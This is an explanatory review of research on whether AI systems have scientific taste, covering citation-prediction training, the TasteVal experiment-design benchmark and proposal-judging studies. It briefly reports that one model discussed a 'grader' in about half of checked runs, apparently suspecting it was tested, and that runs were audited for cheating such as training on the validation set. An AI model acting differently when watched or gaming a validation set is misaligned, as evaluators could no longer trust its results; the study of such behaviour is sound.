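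Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models to pick the more cited of two papers. They made 720,341 pairs from a set of 2.1 million papers. Both papers in a pair came from the same field and year, and one had significantly more citations. The model read the title and abstract of each paper and received a reward for choosing correctly. Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter model from 69.7% to 82.7%. Each doubling of the training data added roughly the same number of percentage points. The model also scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, which were newer than those in its training pairs.

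GPT-5.4 Thinking, the best model not trained for this task, scored 81.6% on the main test. With 1,000 test pairs, the 1.1-point difference between it and the smaller trained model could easily be chance, and in computer science GPT-5.4 led 87.5% to 83.5%. GPT-5.4 had apparently learned about as much of this kind of taste from general training as the smaller model did from hundreds of thousands of examples.

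Tong and colleagues then used a trained judge to reward a second model for proposing promising follow-up research. In majority votes by three other language models, its ideas beat the original model's 81.5% of the time. With an untrained judge, the figure was 73.0%, which means much of the improvement didn't depend on learning from citations. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so we don't know whether the ideas were good in practice.

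Citations accumulate after publication and depend partly on the journal's prestige. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, therefore used editors' decisions instead. They reduced each article to a short pitch with its question and theory but no methods, results or names. They then trained models to predict which of four tiers the article's journal belonged to, using 2,094 to 5,593 examples in each of eight fields.

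In management, a model with 4 billion parameters put 59.2% of 120 pitches in the right tier, compared with 25% for guessing. Eleven frontier models averaged 31.1%. A majority vote among 48 journal editors and editorial board members was right 41.6% of the time, excluding ties.

These figures probably exaggerate the trained model's advantage in taste. Six of the 11 frontier models never put a pitch in the lowest tier, and the experts agreed much more about which pitches were better than about which tier they belonged to, so part of what the model learned was where the boundaries between journal tiers are. Training helped much less when the task was to say which of two pitches came from a higher tier. A trained GPT-4.1 scored 84.3% on that task, compared with 76.0% for its untrained version and 78.7% for GPT-5.2.

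### Fashion, transfer and ageing

Papers on popular topics get more citations partly because more people are working on those topics. One of Tong and colleagues' trained models generated an explanation for a choice that included "citation momentum". The benefit of training remained when the researchers compared papers matched by topic, or by author and institution, which rules out some simple explanations. But the model could still favor ideas that resemble recent successes. Gong and colleagues warn that editorial decisions have a similar bias towards incremental work and dominant approaches.

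The bias matters most for ideas that go against prevailing opinion. Neural networks were out of favour for much of the 1990s and 2000s, and a model trained on citations from those years might well have advised against them. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites a study of 41.3 million papers which found that scientists who use AI receive 4.84 times as many citations, but that AI adoption narrows the range of topics scientists study by 4.63%. Research systems trained to seek citations could narrow that range further.

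Taste learned in one field also transfers only partly to others. The table shows accuracy in the training field and in other fields, with a comparison for the other fields. The tests differ, so the rows cannot be compared with each other.

| Training field | Same field | Other fields | Comparison in the other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language leaderboards (Mule and colleagues) | 77.1% | 45.7% | 46.0% (untrained GPT-5) |
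| Computer science citations (Tong and colleagues) | 82.7% | 70.9% (physics) | 64.4% (same model, untrained) |
| Management journals (Gong and colleagues) | 55.0% | 37.9% | about 32% (frontier models) |

Mule and colleagues' finding may understate how much taste transfers between fields, because their test in other fields included pairs with nearly equal results. Still, all three findings are consistent with Sourbut's view that general principles transfer but most taste is specific to a field.

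Gong and colleagues also measured how quickly taste goes out of date. A model trained on management articles from 2015–2020 scored 46.7% on articles from after June 2025, while the same model trained on more recent articles scored 58.3%. Chance is 25%, so the model trained on older articles beat chance by about a third less, though part of the difference may come from having fewer training examples. AI research changes faster than management research, so its records probably go out of date faster too.

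### The experiments nobody ran

A laboratory learns the results only of the experiments it runs, which Air Street Press' *AI needs science's search history* describes as the selective labels problem. Suppose a laboratory considers 1,000 ideas and runs 100, of which 60 succeed. Its taste is excellent if only 5% of the other 900 would have worked, but its choices were no better than random if 60% would have. The results of the 100 experiments are the same in both cases, so a model can learn to imitate the laboratory's choices without anyone knowing whether they are good.

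The records also mix judgment with local circumstances. If a laboratory never uses an expensive microscope because it doesn't own one, a model trained on its records could learn that the microscope is rarely useful.

Researchers leave many of their experiments out of published papers, especially the failures. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues that models trained on these papers learn too little about how ideas fail. It isn't clear how much this harms their judgment. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes testing whether models make more errors in medical fields with more publication bias.

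Some evidence suggests that records of failure are useful. Wang (2026), in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, gave research agents a shared collection of earlier failed attempts. These agents solved new problems in mathematical physics that agents without the collection could not, and used fewer tokens.

Air Street Press recommends recording the options, their expected results and the resources each would need before every decision, and sometimes running the second choice as well. Such records are easier to keep in AI research than in biology because much of the work already happens in software that logs it. Anthropic, for example, compared models' judgment with its researchers' at 129 recorded decision points. Having agents attempt the same problem several times, as *Scientist World* does, also shows what happens when they make different choices.

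Companies can afford to run the options they rejected only when the experiments are small, so they will have the fewest complete records for their most expensive decisions.

### Whether taste needs efficient learning or only more records

A large collection of records can make up for inefficient learning when the task is choosing between two described ideas. Wen and colleagues' system outperformed a panel of experts after training on 6,000 outcomes. Someone finishing two projects a year would need 3,000 years to collect that many. Researchers also learn from other people's experiments, so the real difference in experience is smaller, but the system still did not need to learn from as few examples as a person does.

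Models may also be able to learn more general judgment this way. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) took 502 decisions from records of agents' past work and trained a model to choose the better direction. The training improved the model's choices on unfamiliar tasks, and agents that received its advice succeeded more often.

Sample efficiency matters more where records are scarce, as they are for frontier training runs and for research directions that nobody has tried. An AI system could run many small experiments to gain experience, but it would still have to judge which findings hold at a larger scale. People also have few examples to learn from in these cases, so an AI system might match them without having especially good taste. None of these training experiments tested whether a model could find an important problem that nobody had thought to list.

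## How AI systems compare with experts at designing experiments

Research judgment involves not only choosing between ideas that someone else has written down, but also deciding what to try next after each result. TasteVal tests how well models do this. Jaffe and Sherburn give a model a research problem and a fixed amount of compute, let it choose one experiment after another, and compare its results with those of human experts on the same problem.

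Most other tests of research judgment have models rank finished papers, or compare the models' ideas with papers that later did well. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark covers proposals for new research, but it scores models on whether their judgments match those of human researchers. TasteVal's scores come from running the experiments, so a model can do well by being right about something most researchers would get wrong.

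### Separating design from coding

TasteVal divides the work between a Researcher, which is the model under test, and a Coder, which is always Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The Researcher can read the instructions and data, search the web and keep notes, but it can't run experiments. Instead, it describes each one in words to the Coder. Human experts direct the same Coder, which isn't told whether a person or a model wrote the description. Differences in score should therefore come mainly from the choice of experiments.

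After the equal-share baseline in the multilingual sample task, the Coder returns a report with the nine losses, the number of distinct documents, the repeats for each language and a graph of the loss during training. It is not allowed to explain the results or suggest what to do next.

Under the rules, the Researcher can delete lines from a web page, such as menus and cookie notices, use an existing model to judge the quality of documents, and change the order of documents or the learning rate. It can't translate documents or generate new ones. If the loss for Zulu is high, it could clean the Zulu pages, repeat them more often and use less German text, or accept the loss and work on Turkish.

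Other AI systems enforce the division of labor between the Researcher and the Coder. One rejects descriptions that dictate code or leave research decisions to the Coder. For example, it would reject a request to "clean up the Zulu text" because the Coder would have to decide what to remove. Another checks the Coder's reports for advice and leaked test scores. A third answers the Researcher's questions about the Coder's progress. The experts asked it a median of 28 questions per run. The models asked it questions in only 69% of their runs, with a median of four questions in those runs.

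Each attempt has a budget of 40 hours on one H100 and a limit of 120 hours in total. Only time when the chip is working counts towards the 40 hours, so a Researcher can think for a long time without using up its compute. Each Researcher runs one experiment at a time.

The Coder scores every submission on a validation set and a hidden test set. The Researcher sees only the validation score, but the test score determines the final result. A Researcher who tries enough variations will find a few that do well on the validation set by luck, and scoring the final result on the hidden test set removes most of the benefit.

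### The tasks and the experts

The eight tasks involve text and images. They include choosing pretraining data, pretraining and fine-tuning models, predicting human preferences, and training models to withstand prompts designed to make them misbehave. The multilingual task, a published sample, is not one of the eight. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight secret so that models can't learn the answers in training. They also chose tasks on which the best possible score is far above what experts reach, so that the tasks can measure better models later.

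Twenty-four experts took part, all of whom had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and the University of Oxford. Each expert first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field, knowing only roughly what the problem would be. They then worked under the same budgets as the models and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. A model's result is its average over six attempts. The comparison therefore favors the experts, because it sets a model's average result against the best of about three people's attempts.

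The people may also have been at a disadvantage because they had to describe every experiment completely to an assistant that would not fill in gaps, which researchers don't normally have to do. In the experts' best attempts, the monitor rejected an average of 5.6 of their 49 proposed experiments, compared with 0.5 of 24 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Most of the experts' rejected proposals lacked necessary details. This requirement was probably more a nuisance than a serious handicap, because rejections used no chip time and the experts' rejection rate fell by 69% between the first ten GPU hours and the last ten.

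### Measuring taste in hours of compute

TasteVal's main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares how much compute the expert and the model need to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU hours to reach score *s* ÷ model's GPU hours to reach score *s*

Two runs rarely finish with the same score, so *s* is the final score of the worse run. For example, suppose the expert on the multilingual task finishes with a loss of 3.60 after 40 hours, while a model first reaches 3.60 after 20 hours and finishes with 3.30. The expert's run is worse, so *s* is 3.60 and the multiplier is 40/20, or 2.

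If the model had instead finished with a loss of 3.80, and the expert had reached that loss after 10 hours, the multiplier would be 10/40, or 0.25. These losses are invented, but TasteVal uses the same method. It combines runs and tasks with a geometric mean, so a multiplier of 2 on one task and 0.5 on another average to 1.

A multiplier of 2 means that the model needs half the time on the same chip, which doesn't imply that it could do as well in the same time with half as many chips. More time gives a researcher more chances to use one result to choose the next experiment, while extra chips only let them run more experiments at once.

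Comparing every model directly with the experts would give the same multiplier to all models that fail to match the expert's first submission, however bad they are. It would also give a model no credit for anything it achieves after matching the expert's final score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore use GPT-4, the experts and Opus 5.0 as three reference points and compare each model with the one nearest to it in time.

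They then convert the result into a comparison with the experts. If a new model is 1.5 times as efficient as Opus 5.0, and Opus 5.0 is 1.3 times as efficient as the experts, the new model is 1.95 times as efficient as the experts. They convert each task separately because the ratio between two reference points varies up to ninefold across tasks. The figures for the newest models are therefore partly indirect.

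### The results

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. The table shows some of them. The final score is scaled so that a deliberately naive submission gets 0 and the best expert attempt gets 1.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
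| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | | 1.00 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 did significantly better than the experts. On average, it needed about 17 hours of chip time to match what they achieved in 40. Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.0 also had multipliers above 1, but their intervals include 1, so they may be no better than the experts. The experts needed just under three hours of chip time to match what o1 achieved in 40.

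The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between them. Opus 5.5 refused one task. When Jaffe and Sherburn scored everyone on the other seven, its multiplier was 2.25, almost the same as on all eight.

A run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including about $100 for chip time. An expert's run cost $9,123, or 32 times as much, with salary counted at $119 an hour.

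A model could also cheat to raise its score, for instance by training on the validation set, which every task forbids. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor examine every run, confirmed each suspected violation themselves, and threw out the invalid submissions. The auditor flagged none of the submissions that Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.0 chose as final.

Older models tended to find one workable approach and then try different settings for it. Newer models kept finding improvements for longer. GPT-5 improved its test score after the first 30 GPU hours in 21% of its runs, while Fable 5.1 did so in 43%.

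Progress became much faster in late 2025. The compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months (interval 6.6 to 54) before December 2025 and every 3.0 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0) afterwards. The best place to divide the trend is 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, but the exact date is uncertain. When Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the analysis on 1,000 random resamplings of the tasks and runs, the change fell on that date in 48% of them.

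The faster rate holds up well under different analyses. The median doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months whichever models were excluded and however the reference points were combined. But the recent trend covers only about three doublings, since the multiplier rose about eightfold from GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5.

### Why final scores rose more slowly

The models' final scores doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period (interval 8.4 to 29.8 months), with no such acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn call this measure the performance multiplier, which does not account for how much of the 40 hours a model needed.

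In the invented example, suppose the naive submission has a loss of 4.20. The expert's loss of 3.60 is an improvement of 0.60, and the model's loss of 3.30 is an improvement of 0.90. The model's final score is therefore 0.90/0.60, or 1.5, while its compute multiplier is 2.

The two measures can change at very different rates because a researcher makes most of the progress early in a run. Suppose the expert gets halfway to the final score in 2 hours, 80% of the way in 10 hours and 90% in 20 hours. A model that takes 40 hours to reach one of these scores gets the following multiplier.

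| Model's final score | Expert's hours to the same score | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 40 | 1 |

Close to the expert's level, a small gain in score saves many hours. A model that improves from 0.5 to 0.8 has a final score 1.6 times as high and a multiplier five times as high. Going from 0.8 to 1.0 raises the score by only a quarter but makes the multiplier four times as high.

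The real results follow this pattern. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, final scores rose about threefold and compute multipliers about ninefold. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, final scores rose only by a factor of 1.6, while compute multipliers rose eightfold. Between Opus 5.0 and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose from 1.29 to 2.30, while the final score barely changed, from 1.11 to 1.14.

Part of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from the shape of these curves. A steady rise in the quality of models' final results could make the compute multiplier rise faster and faster as models approach the experts. Growth in final scores may also have sped up a little. The strongest sign of a change in their trend falls on the same day in December 2025, but it isn't statistically significant (p = 0.12).

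The compute multiplier is better for estimating how much sooner a laboratory could get a result that an expert would also reach, and the time saved would matter a lot if the laboratory had many such problems waiting. To judge whether an AI researcher gets further than people on one problem, the final score is better, and so far the best models get only a little further. Neither measure shows whether the extra improvement was scientifically interesting, since a gain of 0.1 might come from a useful discovery or from a better learning rate.

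### Whether the models had new ideas

To find out how original the work was, Jaffe and Sherburn had Anthropic's Fable 5.0 sort 540 official submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, into four groups. Fable 5.0 searched the literature before classifying each submission.

- Tuned submissions follow an existing recipe with different settings.
- Composed submissions combine several published methods, each essentially unchanged.
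- Modified submissions change the structure of at least one published method.
- Invented submissions contain at least one structural part that does not exist in the literature.

None of the 540 submissions counted as invented. Jaffe and Sherburn also labelled about 1,600 individual experiments from the best tenth of runs to check whether models had tried inventions that failed. They found no inventions there either.

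Better runs went beyond tuning. Runs with a multiplier below 0.5 produced mostly tuned submissions, while runs above that level produced mostly composed ones. Modified submissions were rare until OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, making up at most one in 30 of any earlier model's submissions.

The experts weren't much more inventive than the models. Of their official submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified, and none were invented. The results are therefore poor evidence that models are less original than experts. With 40 hours on one chip, combining good existing methods may be the sensible strategy for anyone. An invention might take longer than that to get working, and its inventor would get no extra credit. The labels also depend on how well Fable 5.0 could search the literature.

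The labels show that recent gains on TasteVal came without new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn think progress could slow if further gains require new ideas.

### More thinking between experiments

A model that has to wait for an experiment could use the time to think. Jaffe and Sherburn tested Opus 5.0 at several levels of reasoning effort, and its multiplier rose from 0.58 at low effort to 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum.

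They then changed the software around the model to stop it from sitting idle between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. On the six tasks in this comparison, Opus 5.0 became 1.38 times as efficient as it had been at maximum effort, and cost 53% more. The interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

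Its behaviour did change. It often wrote down a numerical prediction before an experiment, listed the results that would make it stop a run early, and read more of the literature. Nanda also recommends predicting results to people who want to develop research taste. Predictions may also help a model within a single project, because a wrong one shows which assumption needs checking.

If the gain is real, it affects the argument about compute bottlenecks, because laboratories with too few chips for experiments could partly compensate by having models think harder about each experiment. But they would need additional chips to run those models, and the gain from thinking was modest compared with the differences between model generations.

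### Hiding the score

Researchers often lack a quick and reliable score that measures what they care about, but TasteVal's tasks provide one. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks that didn't give the Researcher such a score. It knew that a hidden score existed but had no validation set, validation scores or description of how the scoring worked.

The change roughly halved the multipliers. Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts, however, had worked with a visible score and would presumably have done worse without it, so 0.54 understates how well Opus 5.0 would compare with experts under the same conditions.

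Both models responded by building their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data as a test set, and the results often predicted the real score poorly. The newer model seems to have been better at choosing what to measure, which is a form of experimental taste.

The two models lost a similar share of their efficiency, so there is no sign that progress is slower on the harder versions. Two models are too few to establish a trend, though. The hidden score also still had a fixed definition of success, whereas in much research people disagree about what a good result would be.

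### Predicting what an experiment will show

Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the validation scores of 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks. The models could read each experiment's description, as well as the descriptions and scores of earlier experiments in the same run.

Scores change a lot in some runs and hardly at all in others, so the researchers made prediction errors comparable by dividing each one by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in that run. If that average was 0.10 and the prediction was off by 0.04, the scaled error would be 0.4.

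Predicting that the new score would equal the last one gave an average error of 0.608. Some error is unavoidable because training involves chance. To estimate how much, the researchers reran 24 of the experiments nine times each with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. They estimated a minimum error of about 0.211. Models' average error is now about halfway between the two figures.

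Models have improved slowly, by about 0.05 a year. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of the gap around October 2030. The true gap is probably smaller than the one used in this calculation, because the minimum leaves out differences in how the Coder might implement the same description.

The slow improvement in prediction is surprising, given that the compute multiplier doubles every three months. This suggests that models have become better experimenters mainly in other ways, such as knowing more methods or combining them better. Alternatively, small gains in prediction may save a lot of compute, because a model only has to predict roughly which of several experiments will do best.

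### Telling improvement from chance

People still had an advantage in judging whether a result was real. In the strongest human attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the expert used the first experiment to measure how much scores varied between runs of the same recipe. The expert later ignored any improvement from a single run that was smaller than that variation.

In the multilingual task, a researcher could measure how much the loss varies between runs by shuffling the same documents into several orders and training on each. If the losses ranged from 3.60 to 3.63, a 0.01 drop from a new filter would not be enough to show that the filter worked. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated experiments in this way.

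Fable 5.1 also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time. Partly for this reason, it seldom abandoned an idea while an experiment was running, except when it found a bug. The experts cancelled more than five experiments per run in their best attempts, compared with 0.6 for Fable 5.1 and 1.6 for Opus 5.5.

These habits don't seem to have harmed the models much on TasteVal, where the strongest models were among the best at choosing final submissions whose validation scores held up on the hidden test set. However, Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately made scoring precise. The same habits could do more harm in research with noisier results, particularly when an AI system bases several further experiments on an improvement that was due to chance.

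Letting a model write its own code doesn't fix the problem. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs, it did about three times as many training runs as when the jobs were split, but it was slightly more likely to pursue random fluctuations in the validation score.

### Reasons the results may be too high or too low

The multiplier probably overstates how well models would do in the most important research at a frontier laboratory. Each TasteVal task runs on one chip, scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, and nobody has to coordinate with other researchers. Jaffe and Sherburn rated their tasks on METR's 16-item checklist for task messiness. TasteVal averaged 7.5, about double the 3.7 for an earlier set of METR tasks. But Jaffe and Sherburn assigned the ratings themselves, and several of the items their tasks lack are among the most important in frontier research.

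Fable 5.1 may also have behaved differently because it suspected it was being tested. In about half of the 16 runs the researchers checked, it discussed a "grader" or "verifier", usually when deciding to follow the stricter interpretation of a rule. They found no similar statements in 16 runs of GPT-6 Astra.

Other features of the study may make the multiplier too low. The Coder was always Opus 4.8, which was no longer the best model, and Jaffe and Sherburn made little effort to optimize the software and instructions for each Researcher. Models might also do better if as much money were spent on them as on the experts. At $282 a run, a laboratory could make 32 attempts for the price of one expert's and keep the best. However, those attempts would use up to 1,280 hours of chip time instead of 40, so the comparison of how well each side uses compute would no longer be fair. Spending the money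 on longer thinking would avoid that problem, but the test with Opus 5.0 suggests the gains would be only moderate.

A different budget would probably not have changed who won. When the researchers cut every run short and recalculated, Opus 5.5 stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 at every budget from 10 hours upwards. They also saw no clear sign that experts would overtake models with more than 40 hours.

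The rate of progress is also uncertain in both directions. Laboratories run many experiments at once, so TasteVal understates progress if models are improving faster at using parallel compute than at running experiments one after another. Laboratories may also not yet be training models specifically for experimental taste. If the recent gains came from better general ability, such training could speed up progress.

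### Whether this is taste or optimisation

In TasteVal, the Researcher sees a score showing whether each experiment worked, so one could reasonably object that the benchmark measures how well models optimise a metric. The novelty labels support this objection, since the winning submissions mostly combined known methods. The drop when the score was hidden also supports it, although the small sample weakens that evidence. Jaffe and Sherburn accept much of the objection and attribute progress on TasteVal mainly to "shallow and moderate optimization".

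Optimising a number with very few attempts still requires judgment. GPT-4 proposed about 85 experiments per run, compared with about 24 for Opus 5.5, but achieved a multiplier of 0.03, so trying more things was not enough. The experts also got their scores mostly by tuning and combining existing methods, and choosing which combination to try next is a large part of many researchers' work. It seems fair to call this experimental taste, although it is probably the easiest kind to train, because each task comes with a score to learn from.

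The objection is much stronger against treating TasteVal as a test of research taste in general. TasteVal always supplies the research problem, so it tests what *TastyBench* calls tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach a problem, and not the ability to choose the problem itself. As Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge, forecasts that apply their three-month doubling time to all of taste will overestimate the rate of progress if problem selection improves more slowly.

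Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, now thinks that AI capable of fully improving itself is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028, according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026). His reasons include TasteVal and recent mathematical results that look creative. The mathematical results may be better evidence of originality, since TasteVal found no inventions. In both cases, though, a system that solves a problem well may not have been able to recognise that the problem was worth solving.

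## How well AI systems choose problems and judge proposals

TasteVal leaves out the choice of problem, which no computer can score. To test whether a model chooses problems well, researchers have instead taken the right answers from later publications and citations, experts' preferences, and the results of running the experiments.

### Predicting citations

An early attempt, *TastyBench*, measured taste by citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gathers citations. The researchers reasoned that a paper many people quickly build on has probably helped the field. They took 200 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models and kept 38 that proposed new algorithms for mathematics, coding or reasoning. They had a model reduce each abstract to its core idea, without the results, and asked other models which of two ideas was the better project. They turned these choices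 into a ranking and compared it with the papers' citation velocity over their first 15 months.

GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about equally badly, even when the prompt stated that citations were the only goal. The researchers concluded that the models did not have superhuman taste, but were reluctant to call the models' taste worse than human because they suspected that citation velocity was a flawed measure.

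Citations are predictable to some extent, since models that Tong and colleagues later trained picked the more cited of two papers over 80% of the time. But a model can predict citations without judging the idea. *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models a frozen collection of older papers, with no internet access, and asked for over 30,000 forecasts. One task was to predict which of four papers from the same conference would get the most citations. The model saw the authors' names as well as the abstracts, so it could do well by recognising a famous research group. Ye and colleagues call their benchmark "semi-verifiable" because anyone can check the citation counts, but the counts are an imperfect measure of how good the ideas were.

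### Matching what researchers went on to publish

Another approach is to have models write their own ideas and see whether people later publish similar ones. Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B write 200 ideas, half with the help of a search through papers published before June 2023 and half without it. A program compared each idea with 27,589 AI papers from the following 30 months. An idea with no close match scored zero, and any other idea got the score of its best match:

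score = 0.6*c* + 0.4*v*

Here *c* is the paper's citation count, scaled so that the most cited paper gets 1, and *v* is 1 if the paper appeared at a top conference and 0 otherwise.

Ideas written with the search averaged 0.297, compared with 0.119 for the others. A language model rated the two groups almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Among the search-based ideas, those the model rated as more novel tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.29. Jiang concludes that language models overrate ideas that sound original. For example, the model gave 8 out of 10 to a proposed game-theoretic framework for AI alignment that was too broad to match any paper.

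The scoring method partly guarantees this result, because an idea unlike anyone else's gets zero. It also weights conference acceptance heavily. A conference paper with no citations scores 0.4, while a paper published elsewhere with half as many citations as the most cited one scores 0.3. The median search-based idea scored 0.403, about the score for matching a barely cited conference paper. Llama's training data also extended to December 2023, so it may have included some of the papers the model was supposed to anticipate, though this would have helped both sets of ideas.

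*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with whole research communities in four areas: machine learning systems, code generation, automated research, and world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will change. AI agents searched the literature up to the end of 2025 and wrote proposals for new work. The researchers compared more than 90,000 proposals with about 11,600 papers that people published in the same areas between January and August 2026.

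A language model compared each paper with the five most similar proposals and checked whether any had the same type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach or research plan. Rarer matches counted for more. If a fraction *p* of the papers in an area shared a feature with another paper, a match on that feature had a weight of −log₂ *p*. In machine learning systems, 28% of papers shared a problem with another paper and 4% shared an approach, so a matching problem counted for 1.8 and a matching approach for 4.6.

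The researchers also measured how well the papers matched one another and called this the human level. It was low, at 10.5% to 13.9% of the maximum, because most papers take their own approach. On average, the agents reached 18% of the human level for ideas and 26% for the literature they chose to cite. The table shows how often the agents matched papers on machine learning systems when each agent was assigned a topic.

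| Feature of the paper | Matched by another 2026 paper | Matched by Llama 4 Scout | Matched by DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 28.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% |
| Motivation | 42.6% | 20.3% | 3.0% |
| Approach | 4.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Research plan | 7.2% | 0.9% | 0.04% |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that models can find the directions a community works on but rarely arrive at the concrete approaches it takes. One of their examples involves networks made of many specialized parts, called experts, with a router that decides which ones to use. Fetching an expert that isn't in fast memory takes time. In a 2026 paper, researchers retrained the router to favor recently used experts. An AI proposed addressing the same problem by predicting which experts the network would need and loading them early, leaving the network unchanged.

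The claim about approaches is well supported, although people also match one another far less on approaches than on problems. The claim that models find the directions is weaker. It relies largely on a test in automated research, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash covered most of the tasks and methods that the community worked on, though only about half of the combinations. But the agents worked on assigned topics, which the researchers had drawn from earlier literature. Without assigned topics, the same model's proposals covered 36 kinds of task, compared with 200 for the human papers. Models may be able to work across a whole field when given topics, but this is different from finding the topics themselves.

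The human authors also had an advantage, because someone writing in August 2026 could have read seven months of papers that the agents couldn't see, and two people reacting to the same new result might well have similar ideas. When Zhong and colleagues used more agents to produce up to 17 times as many proposals, the matches levelled off far below the human level.

A proposal that matches no paper could still be a good idea that nobody else has had. To test this, Zhong and colleagues asked 11 reviewers to rate 96 proposals and 96 papers without telling them which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the reviewers rated the proposals' chance of success at 50 on average and the papers' at 71. The gap was 15 points for proposals that matched a paper and 26 points for those that matched none, so the unmatched proposals were generally weaker.

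That evidence has limits. The reviewers guessed that 86% of the proposals were AI-written, which may have influenced their ratings, and the papers described ideas that had already worked well enough to publish. A low average also doesn't rule out a few excellent proposals, which could matter more than all the others. Matching more human ideas didn't mean writing better proposals, either. Llama 4 Scout matched more than any of the other five models, but reviewers rated its proposals only 22.5 overall, compared with 36 to 47 for the others.

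### Agreeing with experts

Expert opinion may be the only practical standard for some research. Much AI safety work concerns the behaviour of future systems, so nobody can yet check the result. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. One question was what research would help when defences do well on benchmarks but fail against new kinds of attack. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5.

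Four of the researchers judged the three proposals for each question. Each first scored the proposals alone, then discussed disagreements with a partner and revised their scores. Since each question had two separate pairs of researchers, Baig and colleagues could compare one pair's preferences with the other's. The table shows how often the two pairs agreed on which of two proposals for the same question was better.

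| Preferences included | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strongly confident, before discussion | 59% |
| Strongly confident, after discussion | 68% |
| Strongly confident, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% |

Before any filtering, the experts agreed about as often as they would have by chance. Discussion alone didn't increase agreement, but it seems to have done so when the researcher felt strongly confident. Transcripts show why talking could settle only some disagreements. In 17% of cases someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone didn't know about relevant earlier work. But 23% came from different expectations about what would work, and 21% from different views of how much importance, practicality and novelty should count.

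The final benchmark includes only preferences from researchers who were strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs, most of which compare proposals for different questions.

Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so to estimate human agreement, Baig and colleagues took a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the original judge, then compared the two scores. The results matched the benchmark 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Filtering the pairs made the answers more reliable but removed the close decisions, where good judgment may be most useful.

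Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 60%, the highest of 19 models. That score alone is weak evidence of skill, because the best of 19 models guessing independently on 92 pairs would typically score about 59%. Two other results suggest that Fable 5 has some judgment. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and it scored 69% on the 74 pairs of proposals for different questions.

These figures imply that it got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right, much worse than guessing. In those pairs, both proposals answered the same question. Models often focused on how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Part of the gap between models and experts may therefore come from a habit that developers could correct, rather than from poor judgment of research.

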